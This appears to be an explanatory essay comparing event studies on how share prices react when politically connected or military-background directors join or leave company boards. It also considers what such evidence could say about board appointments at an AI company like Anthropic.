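**Illustration: three days around an announcement**

These are invented figures for a share with a beta of 1.2. They leave out Zhang's small adjustment for the interest on safe investments.

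| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | −0.5% |
| Announcement | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Day after | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | −0.3% |
| Total | 1.0% | 1.2% | −0.6% | −1.8% |

The share price fell by 0.6 per cent in total, but investors would normally have expected a rise of 1.2 per cent, so the abnormal loss is 1.8 per cent. If the company was worth $1 billion beforehand, investors seem to have judged that the news reduced its value by about $18 million.

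### Did investors want the officials to leave?

Forcing connected directors out should lower a company's share price if they help shareholders, and raise it if they cost more than they bring in. *Politically connected boards, value or cost* found that prices rose, while Zhang found that they fell, although both studied the same rule and mainly the same kind of director.

| | *Politically connected boards, value or cost* | Zhang |
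|---|---|---|
| Companies studied | 139 with a director whom the rule covered (main group) | 418 that later lost a connected independent director |
| Abnormal return over three days around the rule | +1.08 per cent | −0.04 per cent, not statistically significant |
| Abnormal return over 12 days around the rule | Not part of the main result | −2.0 per cent |
| Abnormal return when a connected director's resignation became public | +0.89 per cent before the rule, no clear effect afterwards | +1.3 per cent over three days and +3.7 per cent over 12, all after the rule |
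| Explanation | The directors cost shareholders more than they brought in | The rule made connected companies riskier until the directors left |

*Politically connected boards, value or cost* explains its findings in terms of agency costs, the losses shareholders suffer when the people running a company serve their own interests. Politicians do not need a good reputation in business, so they have little reason to supervise managers carefully, and managers may reward them for not doing so. The gains were larger at private companies than at state-owned ones.

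Zhang's explanation is political risk. During the anti-corruption campaign, investigators were more likely to look at companies with officials on their boards. The rule drew attention to these companies, and this risk eased when the officials resigned. Zhang found that the share prices of private companies became less volatile afterwards, which fits this account. The companies' operating performance did not change, which suggests the officials had not been bringing in much business.

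The studies disagree partly because they measure different periods. Zhang found almost no reaction to the rule over three days and a clear loss only over longer periods. Zhang suggests that the news spread slowly because the Party first sent the rule through internal channels. That is plausible, but a longer period also gives unrelated news more time to affect prices. Because every company faced the same rule on the same date, one piece of news about state contracts or bank lending that month could have moved many of their shares together.

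The two studies also covered different companies. The main group in *Politically connected boards, value or cost* had directors who were serving officials or had retired within three years. Zhang also included companies that lost other former officials or members of legislative and advisory bodies, some of whom the rule may not have covered. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because *Politically connected boards, value or cost* also found gains when it selected companies by later resignations.

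The resignations themselves happened on many different dates, so one week's news is less likely to distort the results. The results after the rule differ here too, but *Politically connected boards, value or cost* covers resignations only through 2014, while Zhang's data include the many in 2015.

Other research gives mixed evidence on whether connected directors benefit shareholders. *Resignation of officials as independent directors and firm performance* (2020) found that companies performed worse after officials left their boards, as measured by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Li and Cheng (2020), in *What Do Private Firms Do after Losing Political Capital*, studied companies whose connected independent directors died suddenly. These deaths are close to a natural experiment because neither the company nor the government chose their timing. Afterwards,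 the companies received fewer bank loans and tax benefits but increased their investment in physical assets by 28 per cent.

El Nayal, van Oosterhout and van Essen (2021), in *Ties That Bind and Grind?*, offer a way to reconcile such findings. They argue that politicians on boards are likely to bring valuable resources but less likely to guard shareholders' interests. Investors' reactions should then depend on how much a company needs those resources and how well others supervise its managers.

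### Why a share price does not measure safety

Even if the studies agreed, they would not show whether former officials make companies safer. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect and the risks to those profits. It reflects the cost of an accident only if the company is likely to bear that cost through lawsuits, fines or lost customers.

Suppose a director's contacts let a company skip $10 million of safety work each year, and the extra accidents cost workers and neighbours $30 million, none of which the company pays. Removing the director would make people safer, but shareholders would lose the $10 million saving, and an event study would measure only the resulting fall in the share price.

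Politically connected companies in Fisman and Wang's sample were both more profitable and deadlier for workers than unconnected ones. Their shares fell after a worker died, probably because they had lost their political protection. That protection would have supported the share price before the accident.

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors' reactions to its future board appointments will be easy to observe. If the share price rises after a retired general joins, investors might expect better security, more defence contracts or gentler regulation, while a fall might mean they expect the general to delay profitable models, which could be good for safety.

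### Securities enforcement and elections in the United States

American research gives similar reasons to separate a company's conduct from how the government treats it. Maria Correia's *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014) found that politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement over their financial reporting, and received smaller penalties when they did. The paper measured connections by long-term campaign contributions and lobbying, not by directors' careers.

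Contributions had a stronger effect when they went to politicians who were well placed to put pressure on the SEC. This is evidence against the explanation that connected companies kept more honest accounts, because honest accounting would not depend on which politician received the money. The study still shows only an association, because companies choose whether to donate and lobby. A company with no former officials on its board can also have strong political connections through donations and lobbying.

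For *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2009) collected the political backgrounds of directors at large American companies in the S&P 500. Share prices rose abnormally when companies announced that they were nominating politically connected directors. After the Republicans won the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it.

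The election result is better evidence of cause than the nominations, because a company can time a nomination but does not choose the president. However, *Politically connected boards, value or cost* points out that the election changed the value of existing directors without changing who sat on the board. A company might also have had other links to the winning party. The study measures what connections are worth to investors and does not measure accidents or misconduct.

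The difference between parties fits Anthropic's experience in its dispute with the Pentagon, where ties to earlier administrations gave it little visible protection.

### Military service and fraud

The most encouraging evidence is about executives' character more than their political contacts. In *Military CEOs* (2015), Efraim Benmelech and Carola Frydman found that large American companies were up to 70 per cent less likely to be involved in fraud when their chief executives had served in the armed forces. These companies also invested more cautiously and performed better when their industries were in difficulty.

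People who choose to join the armed forces may already differ from those who do not. Benmelech and Frydman therefore used differences in executives' chances of serving that were outside their control, such as whether they were of military age during a war. This makes it more likely that service itself influenced the executives. However, companies still chose which veterans to appoint, so the study does not fully prove that service prevented fraud.

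A habit of following rules could make a former officer on an AI company's board quicker to object when executives want to skip a required test. The habit may help less when no rule sets how safe a model must be, because the director then has to argue for a limit. A habit of obeying superiors could also make the director less willing to object to a chief executive or a government customer.

*Military CEOs* covers executives who ran their companies, whereas Nakasone is one member of a committee. Many of those executives had served for a few years when young and did not owe their later jobs to military contacts. The paper therefore provides evidence about the effect of military training, but not about the contacts that a retired general with recent access to the Pentagon also brings. James Mattis defended Theranos despite decades of military experience, though one director's case cannot disprove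 an average across many companies.
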